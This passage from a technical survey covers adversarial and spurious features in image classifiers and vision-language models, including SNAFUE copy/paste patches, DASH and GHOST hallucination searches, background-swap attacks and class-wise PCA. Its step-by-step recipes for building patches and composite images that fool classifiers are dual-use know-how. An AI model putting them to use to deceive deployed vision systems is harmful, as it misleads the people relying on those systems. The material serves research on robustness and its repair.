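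### From coloured circles to a traffic light

To find natural objects, Casper and colleagues left out the disguise terms and trained each patch on photographs of a single class. The patches that made ResNet-50 mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles. The researchers guessed that a traffic light might work too, and pasted a photograph of one into a photograph of a bee. The classifier gave "bee" a probability of 55% for the original photograph and "fly" a probability of 97% for the altered one.

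The real photograph tests the guess that the circles cause the error. A generated patch might instead fool the network through a pattern too subtle for people to notice. A traffic light has coloured circles but is unlikely to contain the same hidden pattern. But it also has a dark casing and a distinctive outline, so the result doesn't prove that the circles caused the error.

The published examples show that these errors exist, but not how often the attacks succeed, because the researchers selected the examples in two rounds. For nearly every attack, they tried up to ten natural images and chose one. They then showed the six photographs, out of 50, on which that image had raised the target's probability most, and reported mean probabilities for those six. An object could therefore look effective even if it had no effect on the other 44 photographs.

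The method has one clear advantage over synthesising images of what a class looks like to the network. Those images show what is typical of a class, and related classes have much of that in common, whereas a patch trained on bee photographs only has to add what they lack to be classified as flies. When Casper and colleagues synthesised images that strongly activate "bee" and "fly", they found little in the fly images that resembled a traffic light. Their patches had also suggested that adding a blue object would make the network classify an Indian elephant as an African one, but the synthesised African elephants were no bluer than the Indian ones.

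### SNAFUE

The bee attack still needed someone to think of a traffic light. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated this step with SNAFUE, short for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. An embedding here is the list of activations that an image produces in the classifier's last feature layer. The victim was a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. For each pair of an original class and a target class, the search has five steps:

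1. Train 30 synthetic patches with the generator and keep the ten most effective.
2. Compute an embedding for each of them, and for every image in a collection of natural patches.
3. Find the 300 natural patches whose embeddings are closest to any of the synthetic ones. Leave out any patch for which the classifier ranks the target among its ten most likely classes.
4. Paste each of the 300 at random locations into 50 photographs of the original class.
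5. Keep the ten that raise the target's probability most.

The paper reports a collection of 265,457 natural patches, although the sizes it lists for the separate sources add up to 245,457. The images need no labels, so the search, unlike Mu and Andreas's formulas, isn't limited to concepts that somebody has named.

SNAFUE measures how close two embeddings are by comparing their directions and ignoring their lengths, as CLIP does when it matches an image with a class name. Before the comparison, it reduces the weight of features whose activations vary across the synthetic patches. The weight of a feature is one minus the ratio of its activations' standard deviation to their mean, or zero if that is negative. If a feature has activations of 4, 5 and 4 on three synthetic patches, its weight is 0.87. A feature with activations of 0, 6 and 0 has a weight of zero, because two of the patches evidently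 work without it.

SNAFUE also multiplies each synthetic patch's whole embedding by a measure of how well that patch fooled the classifier. As the paper describes it, this should make almost no difference, because multiplying an embedding by a positive number changes its length but not its direction. Only the weakest patch, which gets a factor of zero, is affected.

Testing every natural patch on 50 photographs would take about 13 million runs of the classifier per pair of classes, while testing the shortlist of 300 takes 15,000. Most of the remaining computation goes into training the synthetic patches, but SNAFUE needs few of them. Any number from 4 to 64 gave similar results, whereas testing more natural patches improved them. Much of SNAFUE's success therefore comes from trying candidates on real photographs, as it did in the attacks on single pixels. Casper and colleagues didn't run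 the search with 300 randomly chosen natural patches, so it isn't clear how much the synthetic ones contribute.

### Related and unrelated classes

Casper and colleagues first tested SNAFUE by trying to reproduce all nine earlier copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers they knew of, including the baseball and noodle attacks. SNAFUE found patches that worked for all nine, and in most cases they resembled the objects people had found. It also found some new ones.

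They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of related classes, matching each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five the classifier most often confused it with. A smaller test used 100 pairs of unrelated classes, in which the original class was a kind of clothing, such as "cardigan", and the target was something found in traffic, such as "streetcar". They defined a patch's success rate as the percentage of photographs classified as the target with the patch, minus the percentage without it. The table shows how many patches reached at least 50%.

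| Patches tested | Number | At least 50% successful |
|---|---|---|
| Related classes, ten patches per pair | 50,000 | 3,451 (6.9%) |
| Related classes, best patch per pair | 5,000 | 963 (19.3%) |
| Crops from photographs of the target class | not given | 10.4% |
| Clothing to traffic, ten patches per pair | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) |

The paper prints 19.5% for the second row, but 963 out of 5,000 is 19.3%.

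The crops are a useful comparison because they went through the same amount of screening. They show part of the target class, yet they reached the threshold in only 10.4% of cases, so 6.9% is a good result for images that mostly show something else. The additions are large, each covering about 15% of the photograph. The search also seems to have chosen and tested its patches on the same 50 photographs per class, which would make the success rates somewhat too high.

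Casper and colleagues also report that for all but one of the 5,000 related pairs, some natural patch fooled the classifier on at least one photograph. The same was true of 87 of the 100 unrelated pairs. Each pair had 500 trials, with ten patches each tried on 50 photographs, so a single success is a much weaker result than a patch that works half the time.

Many of the patches are easy to describe. Patches of cats make the classifier mistake envelopes for cartons, and patches of young children make it mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute these errors to the training data, in which cats presumably sit in cartons and children ride tricycles. They attribute other errors to the way the network represents images, such as when black-and-white birds lead to the label "killer whale" or red and orange cars lead to "fiddler crab".

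Some results are less informative. To make the classifier label a hippopotamus as an Indian elephant, SNAFUE selected pictures of African elephants, which the filter hadn't removed because they belong to a different class. For other pairs of classes, the ten patches had no obvious feature in common, or shared so many that nobody could tell which one mattered. The search also can't find a useful object if the collection contains no example of it.

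A person still has to say what the ten patches share. Casper and colleagues tried to automate this, using one model to caption each patch and a 2022 version of ChatGPT to summarise the captions. The summaries identified the cats and the children but described the black-and-white birds only as birds, leaving out the colouring that probably caused the error. Today's models would likely do better. But a readable set of patches doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted triggers in a network and found that people using even the best tools, including SNAFUE, identified the right trigger less than half the time.

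### Why related classes are easier

The approximation behind the whale and baseball example also gives a general condition on the object's size. Suppose the original class leads the target by $g$ logits in the untouched photograph, and an image filled with the object favours the target over the original class by $q$. If the object covers a share $s$ of the photograph, the target overtakes the original class when

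$$sq>(1-s)g,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s>\frac{g}{g+q}.$$

Now suppose the target leads the object's own class by $g'$ in the untouched photograph, and trails it by $q'$ in the image filled with the object. The target stays ahead of the object's class only while

$$s<\frac{g'}{g'+q'}.$$

With the whale's numbers, $g=2$, $q=12$, $g'=7$ and $q'=8$, these conditions give the same range as before, 14% to 47%. Choosing a related target widens this range at both ends by making $g$ small and $g'$ large, because a photograph of a whale already contains a good deal of evidence for "shark" and none for "baseball".

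At SNAFUE's patch size of 15%, an object can close a gap of only about $0.18q$, so a gap of 2 requires a $q$ of about 11 and a gap of 8 requires about 44. Few natural objects are likely to favour "streetcar" over "cardigan" that strongly. An optimised patch can combine features that don't occur together in natural objects, which fits the finding that most synthetic patches worked on more than half of the clothing photographs.

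The near failure between unrelated classes may therefore be due more to the limits of natural objects than to a weakness in the search. Casper and colleagues left both explanations open. In their earlier work on generated patches, they pasted photographs of randomly chosen target classes into other photographs, and the target's mean probability was only 0.0024. Those patches were smaller, covering a sixteenth of the image, and nobody had screened them. Even so, the result suggests that a picture of the target is seldom enough when the classes are unrelated. Pasting screened crops of streetcars into the clothing photographs would test this directly.

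*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence. It uses a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Each step is steered towards an image that contains elements of both the true class and a wrong one, and that a surrogate classifier gets wrong. The wrong class is either random or the one closest in meaning to the true class. The table gives the share of 2,000 generated images that each victim assigned to any wrong class, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

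| Victim | Random wrong class | Closest wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.9% | 99.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 56.5% | 72.1% |
| Swin-B | 49.0% | 65.2% |
| ViT-H | 36.8% | 45.3% |

Related classes were easier here too, and a second convolutional surrogate gave a similar result. When the surrogate was ViT-H, a large transformer, random classes did slightly better on other models. Collins and colleagues attribute this to visible flaws that made the images harder for any classifier to recognise.

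Comparing the two columns is more informative than looking at the success rates alone. The method deliberately draws features of the wrong class, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable answers. Generated images are also harder to classify than photographs. An older diffusion attack that Collins and colleagues tested with random targets caused errors in 26–40% of cases on models other than the surrogate, and the rate hardly depended on which surrogate it used. Some of those errors were probably due to the generated images rather than the attack.

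### Searching billions of photographs

In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) used much the same method as SNAFUE, optimising an artificial image and then looking for real ones like it. They targeted vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and searched for photographs that made a model answer "yes" to a question such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?" when there was no leopard.

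Let $q(C)$ be the image that a diffusion model produces from an input $C$. DASH adjusts $C$ to minimise

$$-\log p_{\text{model}}\big(\text{"yes"}\mid q(C)\big)-\log\big(1-p_{\text{det}}(\text{object}\mid q(C))\big).$$

The first term pushes the model towards answering "yes". The second uses an object detector, a separate network that locates objects, to keep the real object out of the image. SNAFUE's rule against patches that resemble the target serves a similar purpose. DASH then retrieves the 20 photographs most similar to each optimised image from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. It keeps those that fool the model and in which the detector finds no object. To check that an error is systematic, it retrieves 50 more photographs similar to each success, tests them, and clusters the successful ones.

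DASH also compares two versions of its search, which SNAFUE did not do. In one, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes likely to cause the error, without any information about the model under attack. The other starts its optimised images from the same descriptions, so the two versions differ mainly in the optimisation. Augustin and colleagues ran both on 380 kinds of object.

| Model | Photographs found with written descriptions | Photographs found with optimised images | Clusters, written | Clusters, optimised |
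|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 99,300 | 221,700 | 1,892 | 3,895 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 162,400 | 252,000 | 3,632 | 4,632 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 78,500 | 133,800 | 2,001 | 3,229 |

Optimising against the model found 1.6 to 2.2 times as many photographs as guessing from general knowledge, so access to the model clearly helps, but guessing still found a great many. The written descriptions led to associations that a person might predict, such as water cannons for "fireboat" and sheet music for "cello". The optimised images led to stranger ones, including photographs of beads in which PaliGemma falsely detected a leopard. Augustin and colleagues suggest that this association may come from the name of "leopard beads", a kind of spotted bead, although the beads in the photographs were of other kinds.

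Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, redrew an existing photograph with small changes. They optimised its CLIP embedding with a loss that rewarded the answer "yes" and penalised both similarity to descriptions of the missing object and distance from the original photograph. A diffusion model then generated the altered photograph from the new embedding. In one example, the stem of a banana came to resemble the edge of a knife, and several models reported a knife.

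The method succeeded on 28–32% of photographs for three models, with up to four redrawings of each photograph. The photographs were already related to the object, such as a kitchen scene for "knife". DASH's success rate was about 0.1% on the same collection, but Yazdan Parast and colleagues note that DASH searches for unaltered photographs and was designed for a much larger pool.

Of the images made to fool Qwen2.5-VL, 66.5% also fooled GPT-4o and 58.6% fooled Gemini 2.5 Flash. People who viewed those images said the object was absent in 86.3% of their responses. Some of the images were therefore ambiguous to people too, which may partly explain why they fooled the other models. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

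### Sparse autoencoders and language-model agents

Other successors look for the features a model relies on without generating an attack first. Some use a sparse autoencoder to get around neurons that respond to several unrelated things. This is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations $h$ as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i a_i v_i .$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, and most of the amounts $a_i$ are zero for any one image. Ideally, each component stands for a single recognisable thing. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) split the final image features of several CLIP models into 30,000 components, with at most 64 active per image. They used activation times gradient, as in the activation atlas, to estimate how much each component contributes to the match between an image and a text such as a class name. They then flagged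 components that contribute strongly but whose most typical images don't match any of the expected labels. They found hundreds of surprising components, many of them connected with written text, words with two meanings, or compound nouns. Their method diagram uses the class "cabbage butterfly" and a component labelled "cabbage".

An attacker could use such a list to choose objects to try, for example by pasting a cabbage into a photograph of another butterfly. Dreyer and colleagues set out to find what the models rely on, not to test such attacks. A strong contribution in ordinary images doesn't guarantee that adding the object will change the model's answer. Researchers can also alter the components directly, as *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) does to counter misleading written labels.

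A language-model agent can run the whole cycle of guessing and testing. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes one called SAIA, which needs only the victim model's scores, so a black-box attacker could also use it. SAIA proposes a feature the model might rely on, generates or edits images to test the idea, and writes a conclusion. A separate step then generates new images with and without the supposed feature. If the scores of the two sets don't differ enough, the agent studies the exceptions and starts again. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

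SAIA reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. To measure SAIA's accuracy, Li and colleagues built 130 test models with known dependencies. SAIA's descriptions predicted these models' behaviour better than those of a similar agent without the checking step. They also did better than the best of ten independent runs of that agent, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain.

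SAIA did less well when a model had two dependencies. When a test model needed both features at once, SAIA found both in four cases out of five. When either feature was enough, it found both in only one case out of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. An attacker needs only one working feature, but someone trying to fix the model needs to find both. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so a current model would probably do better.

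SAIA's tests compare images that all contain the object, with and without an extra feature. The results can suggest that removing a feature, such as a crosswalk, would make a detector miss a pedestrian. They don't show whether an empty crosswalk would make the detector report a pedestrian who isn't there.

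## Placing an object on a background that triggers another class

The attacks described so far add something to a photograph or alter some of its pixels. An attacker can also make a composite image by cutting out the object and placing it on a different background. This attack works if the new background provides enough evidence for the class it usually appears with to outweigh the evidence from the object.

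### From a heatmap to a composite image

An attacker who wants a classifier to label birds as fish could proceed as follows:

1. Compute heatmaps for "fish" on many photographs of fish. If they often highlight the water, the network may be using water as evidence for "fish".
2. Collect the photographs in which the water contributes most, remove the fish and fill the holes.
3. Cut a bird out of another photograph.
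4. Paste the bird onto each of the empty backgrounds.
5. Run the classifier on the composite images and keep the backgrounds on which it answers "fish". Do the same with the bird pasted onto another land background, because cutting and pasting can cause errors by itself.

The idea is easiest to see in a classifier that simply adds the object's evidence to the background's. The numbers here are invented logits.

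| Part of the image | "Bird" | "Fish" |
|---|---|---|
| The bird itself | 4 | 1 |
| Land background | 1 | 0 |
| Underwater background | −1 | 5 |
| Total for the bird on land | **5** | 1 |
| Total for the bird underwater | 3 | **6** |

The bird contributes the same amounts in both images, but the classifier's prediction changes from "bird" (98% probability) to "fish" (95%). The bird contributes 3 more to "bird" than to "fish", so any background that contributes over 3 more to "fish" than to "bird" will change the prediction. The underwater background contributes 6 more to "fish".

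A heatmap gives the attacker only some of this information. Grad-CAM's map for "fish" can show the 5 that the water adds to that class, but not the 1 it subtracts from "bird". Software also usually scales each heatmap to its own maximum, so water that contributes 1.5 can look as bright as water that contributes 5. With 1.5, the attack would fail because "fish" would score 2.5 and "bird" 3. In an additive classifier, the attacker could get the exact numbers from the network's logits for the empty background, but would first have to remove the fish from the image, which the heatmap doesn't require.

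Real networks don't add up this neatly, because their layers mix each part of the image with its surroundings. The same water may produce different activations beside a bird than beside a fish. In transformers, every patch can draw on every other patch. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) measured this in ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides an image into 196 patches. In composite images that the model classified correctly and clearly, an average of 142 patches pointed to the object's class. The objects covered about a tenth of the image, or about 20 patches, so most of the patches pointing to the object must have shown background.

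### ImageNet-9

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) was an influential early study of how much classifiers rely on backgrounds. Its dataset, ImageNet-9, groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), each with 5,045 training and 450 test photographs.

They cut out the objects with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings. To make an empty background, they covered the object's bounding box with repeated copies of a strip from elsewhere in the photograph. They avoided neural networks that fill in missing regions, because these might learn to fill a gap in a flower with an insect. They checked the test backgrounds by hand and discarded any that still showed an object of the class.

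The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on several versions of the test images after training on three sets. The larger set has about four times as many photographs as the ordinary one. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

| Test images | Ordinary training set | Larger training set | Objects on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0% | 96.3% | 73.2% |
| Object on black | 63.2% | 84.1% | 74.9% |
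| Object on a background from its own class | 73.8% | 89.9% | 71.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6% | 75.6% | 71.5% |
| Object on a background from the next class in the list | 48.8% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| Background without the object | 40.5% | 43.6% | 14.6% |

The third row controls for the effects of cutting and pasting. Its images have the same rough edges and traces of the old background as those in the fourth row, but the new background still suits the object. For the network with the larger training set, accuracy falls by 6.4 points from the original photographs to the third row. It falls by another 14.3 points from the third row to the fourth, and only this second drop measures the effect of the wrong background.

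Xiao and colleagues measured that second fall in ten networks. It was 13 to 22 points in the five they trained on the larger nine-class set, and 6 to 14 points in the other five, which were trained on all of ImageNet. They couldn't fully explain why training on all of ImageNet helps. Training with finer classes reduced the fall by only 2.3 points, and adding more photographs of the same classes made no clear difference.

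The ordinary network needed the background to get the right answer on about 35% of the unaltered test photographs, while the background misled it on about 3%. This is presumably why networks learn to use backgrounds. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet were better at identifying the class from the background alone, but they also handled mismatched backgrounds better.

### The worst background for each object

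An attacker can choose the background instead of using a random one. For 87.5% of the objects in ImageNet-9, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. The rate was much lower with random backgrounds, where ResNet-50 trained on the larger training set gave a wrong answer of any kind 24.4% of the time. But the 87.5% figure allows many attempts per object. If every test photograph supplied a background, each object could be tried on about 3,600 backgrounds from other classes, much as each photograph in PatchMap had thousands of possible patch positions.

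The results for single backgrounds are more useful to an attacker. The most effective insect background made ResNet-50 classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. An attacker could prepare this one background in advance and use it for any object, with about an even chance of success. Trying all the insect backgrounds raised the share of objects misclassified on at least one of them to only 66.6%. Most insect backgrounds were much less effective than the best one. The 52% may be slightly too high for new objects, since the researchers chose the best background using the same objects they scored it on.

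Xiao and colleagues found these backgrounds by trying them on the objects and counting the errors, without using explanations. They used saliency maps only as a check, on two photographs. In these, the maps for the network trained on random backgrounds highlighted more of the object than the maps for the ordinary network.

Heatmaps might shorten the search. Trying every object on every background from another class would take about 14.6 million runs of the classifier, whereas computing heatmaps for all 450 insect photographs would take 450 runs and might produce a good shortlist. But running the 450 empty backgrounds through the classifier and ranking them by their "insect" logit would take about as many runs. Xiao and colleagues tried neither shortcut, so their results don't show whether using heatmaps would find the best backgrounds.

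### Training on randomised backgrounds

If the background no longer predicts the label during training, the network has little reason to learn from it. The last column of the ImageNet-9 table shows the effect. The network trained on random backgrounds was nearly as accurate with mismatched backgrounds as with matching ones, and barely better than chance when it saw only a background. Compared with ordinary training on the same number of images, its accuracy rose by 18 points on random backgrounds and 22 points on backgrounds from the next class. (The paper's text gives 17.3 for the first figure, but its table implies 18.0.)

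Randomising the backgrounds lowered accuracy on the original photographs by nearly 13 points. The middle column also makes the gain look less impressive, because training on four times as many ordinary photographs gave the same accuracy on backgrounds from the next class, and 96% instead of 73% on the originals. The network trained on the larger set still lost 14 to 19 points when the background was wrong. An ideal comparison would randomise the backgrounds of the larger set as well.

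*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) describes a current form of this training. A small network learns to mark which patches of a photograph contain the object, another network fills the hole left by removing it, and the software pastes objects onto new backgrounds throughout training. Labelling 287 images for the first network took one person a little over four hours. Filling the holes with just the image's average colour lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Failing to mark parts of the object did much more harm, presumably because those parts then remained in the "background".

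The method was tested on Waterbirds, a set of composite images in which waterbirds and landbirds appear on water or land. When the training images contained no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water, an ordinary ResNet-50 was right 33.4% of the time on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Training with swapped backgrounds raised this worst-case accuracy to 92.2% and overall accuracy from 68.4% to 95.1%. But the test images are themselves composites, many with mismatched backgrounds, so these results don't show whether the training still lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs.

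Models that answer questions about images may face a similar trade-off. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 misleading associations and found that training on synthetic counterexamples also helped with associations not covered in that training, but lowered overall performance.

### Generated backgrounds

An attacker can now have an image generator draw a new scene around the object instead of finding a suitable photograph. In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) used one network to outline the object, another to describe the photograph, and a diffusion model to redraw everything outside the outline. They prompted the diffusion model for a scene that matched the description, a coloured background or a textured one. For colours and textures, they tried several prompts and reported the result with the lowest accuracy.

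They also optimised some backgrounds to cause errors. Over 30 steps, the software adjusted the diffusion model's partly finished image and its text input to raise ResNet-50's loss. This was a white-box, untargeted attack on ResNet-50, and they tested the other models on the same images. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The last two columns are averages over seven versions of CLIP and seven of EVA-CLIP, a later model of the same type.

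| Background | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ViT-S | CLIP | EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 99.1% | 97.5% | 77.4% | 91.7% |
| Redrawn from the description | 93.9% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| Coloured | 88.2% | 91.7% | 83.8% | 59.1% | 80.6% |
| Textured | 85.5% | 90.1% | 80.4% | 58.9% | 80.1% |
| Optimised against ResNet-50 | 2.0% | 14.0% | 32.1% | 32.9% | 64.2% |

The second row is the best baseline, because redrawing a suitable background already lowers scores by 5 to 8 points. The first row also favors the ImageNet classifiers, since Malik and colleagues chose photographs that an ensemble of such classifiers usually got right.

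The optimised backgrounds transferred well to other networks, but it isn't clear that they worked by showing scenes that the networks associate with other classes. The optimisation could also have introduced fine patterns or drawn a second object. Pasting the object into a real photograph of a similar scene would help to test this, much as Casper and colleagues used a real traffic light to check their guess about coloured circles.

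Redrawing an image can also distort the object. Malik and colleagues checked an earlier editing method, LANCE, by masking the backgrounds of its images and classifying what was left. Accuracy was much lower than on the original objects, so part of the apparent effect of the background came from distorted objects.

### How accuracy falls as the background becomes less related

Most of these tests only distinguish backgrounds that match the object from those that don't. ImageNet-OOC1k, which Bersch and colleagues released in November 2026, instead measures how closely an object is related to the background's original class. It combines 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 ImageNet classes with 1,137 empty backgrounds, which a generator filled in under human supervision.

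The measure of distance comes from the classifiers themselves. Similar classes tend to have similar weights in a classifier's last layer. If $w_i$ is the list of weights for class $i$, the distance between classes $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_{ij}=1-\frac{w_i\cdot w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|} .$$

Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten networks on a common scale, averaged them, and ranked all the classes by their distance from each background's original class. They then tested 35 models on 953,862 composite images.

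All 35 became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 percentage points from the 25 closest classes to the 25 most distant, with an average of 14.5. This counts all wrong answers, not just those that matched the background's class, so it isn't the success rate of a targeted attack. The backgrounds also weren't selected to fool a model, which is one reason the figure is so much lower than the 87.5% for ImageNet-9.

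Cutting and pasting explains little of the decline. The software ignored distance when choosing each object's size and position, and none of 18 measured properties, such as the object's area or the complexity of its outline, had a correlation with distance above 0.027. However, some objects are harder to recognise than others on any background. After allowing for this, for size and position, and for the general difficulty of each background, the average fall was 9.9 points instead of 14.5, and it was still clear in every model. On a separate sample of 30,000 images, also allowing for visible edges around the object made almost no difference. Bersch and colleagues couldn't rule out mismatches between a particular object and a particular scene, possibly in lighting or perspective.

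The effect depends on how distance is measured. Defining distance by a classifier's own weights and then testing classifiers could be circular, but the 21 models from families not used in the definition still lost 13.3 points of accuracy. When Bersch and colleagues ranked the same images by WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, accuracy fell and then rose again. Backgrounds that a person would judge unrelated to the object may therefore not work well for an attack. An attacker with access to a surrogate's weights can calculate the distances directly.

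Results also varied widely around this average. For 76 of the 260 backgrounds in this test, accuracy tended to rise with distance. Nature scenes mostly followed the general pattern, while rooms, roads and other human settings were more often exceptions. Bersch and colleagues don't know why. An additive classifier could produce both patterns, because a related background supports both the object's class and its closest rivals. For example, a desk might help the network recognise a computer mouse, or push it towards "keyboard". The desk wouldn't help it recognise an unrelated object such as a dog, but a dog would also be harder to confuse with a keyboard.

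### Objects that the patches identify and the answer misses

When a composite image fools a network, the network may have failed to detect the object, or it may have detected the object and still given another answer. Bersch and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases in ViT-B/16. In this transformer, an extra element called the CLS token gathers information from the image patches, and the final layer computes the answer from that token. They applied the final layer to each patch separately, a technique called the logit lens, to see which class it predicted from each one.

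An error counted as "found but lost" if at least 20 of the 196 patches pointed to exactly the right class. On a sample of 75,000 composite images, ViT-B/16 was right 57.2% of the time, and 14.1% of the images, about a third of its errors, were found but lost. In these cases the right class typically ranked second in the final answer, and it was in the top five 98.7% of the time. An average of about 54 patches pointed to it, compared with 142 in the clear successes and 3.5 in the errors where the patches hadn't identified the object.

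The CLS token's prediction moved towards the right class until the second-to-last block, then away from it in the last block, even as more patches came to point to the object. The patches supporting the runner-up also tended to form a tighter cluster than those supporting the wrong answer. Bersch and colleagues corrected some errors by switching to the runner-up when its cluster was tighter, the two logits were close and the two classes were not closely related. This recovered 4,277 of the lost answers and fixed 428 other errors, but made 456 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 5.7 points.

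The rule worked less well on four other transformers, which gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points with the same thresholds. Those thresholds had been chosen on the same images. One of the four models averages its patches instead of using a CLS token, yet 14.9% of its images were still found but lost, so the problem isn't specific to the CLS token.

Most of the fall in accuracy with distance came from images in which few patches pointed to the object, not from these cases. A patch also isn't independent evidence, since it can take its information from other patches. The correction shows that the network often retained usable information about the object, but Bersch and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause of the error.

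### Multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

Roder and Schweighofer also gave the Waterbirds images to models with no special training for the task. A large version of CLIP correctly classified 60.0% of all the images and 31.5% of those in its worst combination of bird and background. Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, scored 86.5% and 70.6% when told to ignore the background, but did considerably worse without that instruction.

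CLIP's low score may be due as much to the labels as to the birds, because "waterbird" and "landbird" both name a background. CLIP's overall accuracy was 92–97% on generated images of four dog breeds in six settings, where the labels don't name a background. Roder and Schweighofer suggest other reasons for the difference, including the large number of dog photographs in CLIP's training data.

CLIP also has trouble with real photographs of animals in unusual places, where cutting and pasting can't be the cause. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a collection of photographs of 45 kinds of animal in common habitats and in uncommon ones, such as grass for a polar bear. CLIP models were significantly less accurate on the photographs taken in uncommon habitats.

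In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked 18 multimodal models whether ordinary photographs contained particular objects, choosing objects that didn't fit the rest of the scene. OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, found 70.9% of them and in one example missed a prominent train in an office. The selection favoured small objects, which are harder to see anyway, so it is fairer to compare objects of similar size. GPT-5 found 84.3% of the large objects in *ORIC*, compared with 94.3% on an established benchmark without this selection. The gap was 17 points for medium objects and 10 points for small ones. In an earlier trial with 50 hand-picked questions, accuracy had dropped from nearly 100% to about 60%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers choose the questions.

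Lin, Su and colleagues (November 2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, report a much larger gap between models and people. They published 4,698 questions about generated images that defy common sense. The best proprietary model they tested answered about 60% correctly, compared with 96% for people. Some of the images show an object in an unlikely place, such as a wooden boat in a bathroom, but others show black bananas or burning ice, and a single image can combine several oddities. The overall score therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the background. None of these tests searches for the worst background for each object, so there is no modern counterpart among them to the 87.5% for ImageNet-9.

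## Spurious features that trigger a class when its object is absent

The background in a composite image has to outweigh the evidence from the object, but a much weaker cue can be enough to cause an error when the object is absent. A harmful spurious feature produces a class label without the class's object, so someone who knows of one can cause the error with an ordinary photograph. Neuhaus and colleagues, who found the hummingbird feeder example, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for such features.

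### Splitting a logit into contributions

The method, class-wise neural PCA, starts from the features $\phi(x)$ in the network's last layer before the logits. Multiplying each feature by its weight for class $k$ gives

$$\psi_k(x)=w_k\odot\phi(x),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In ResNet-50 the result is a list of 2,048 numbers that add up to the logit, apart from the constant $b_k$. This is activation times gradient again, at the one layer where it is exact.

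Neuhaus and colleagues computed the list for each of a class's about 1,300 training photographs, took the average $\bar\psi_k$, and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the lists vary most. Each direction $v_l$ is a combination of neurons and is at right angles to all the other directions. If only some hummingbird photographs contain a feeder, the neurons that respond to feeders rise and fall together, so one direction can correspond to the feeder.

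Direction $l$ contributes

$$\alpha_l(x)=s_l\,d_l(x),\qquad s_l=\sum_j v_{lj},\qquad d_l(x)=\sum_j v_{lj}\big(\psi_{kj}(x)-\bar\psi_{kj}\big)$$

to the logit, where $j$ runs over the 2,048 entries of each list. The distance $d_l(x)$ measures how far the photograph lies from the class average along that direction, and $s_l$ converts it into logit units. The whole logit is then

$$z_k(x)=b_k+\sum_j\bar\psi_{kj}+\sum_l\alpha_l(x).$$

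Suppose a network has only two features, a bird and a feeder. In every hummingbird photograph in the training set, the bird contributes 5 to the "hummingbird" logit, and in one in eight of them a feeder contributes 8 more. The average contributions are 5 and 1, so with $b_k=-1$ the constant part of the logit is 5. Only the feeder's contribution varies across these photographs, so PCA ranks it first. The last column of the table shows the logit after SpuFix, a repair explained below.

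| Photograph | Constant | Feeder direction | Bird direction | "Hummingbird" logit | After SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird, no feeder | 5 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Hummingbird at a feeder | 5 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| Bees on a feeder | 5 | 7 | −5 | **7** | **0** |

If the highest logit among the other classes is 3 for each photograph, the network classifies all three as "hummingbird", even though the last contains no hummingbird.

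### Seeing what a direction responds to

Neuhaus and colleagues used feature visualisation of $\alpha_l$ to find out what a direction stands for, since the formula doesn't show this. They started from a plain grey image and changed it over 200 steps, with a limit on the total change. For the second hummingbird direction, the result showed a feeder and no bird. Starting from grey matters because a photograph of a hummingbird would already contain the bird.

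This step needs an adversarially trained model, meaning one trained on attacked images. In an ordinary network, tiny changes to many pixels can raise a contribution greatly, and the picture would look like noise. Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to such changes, so raising the contribution requires shapes and colours that a person can recognise. The training also lowers accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 57.4% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

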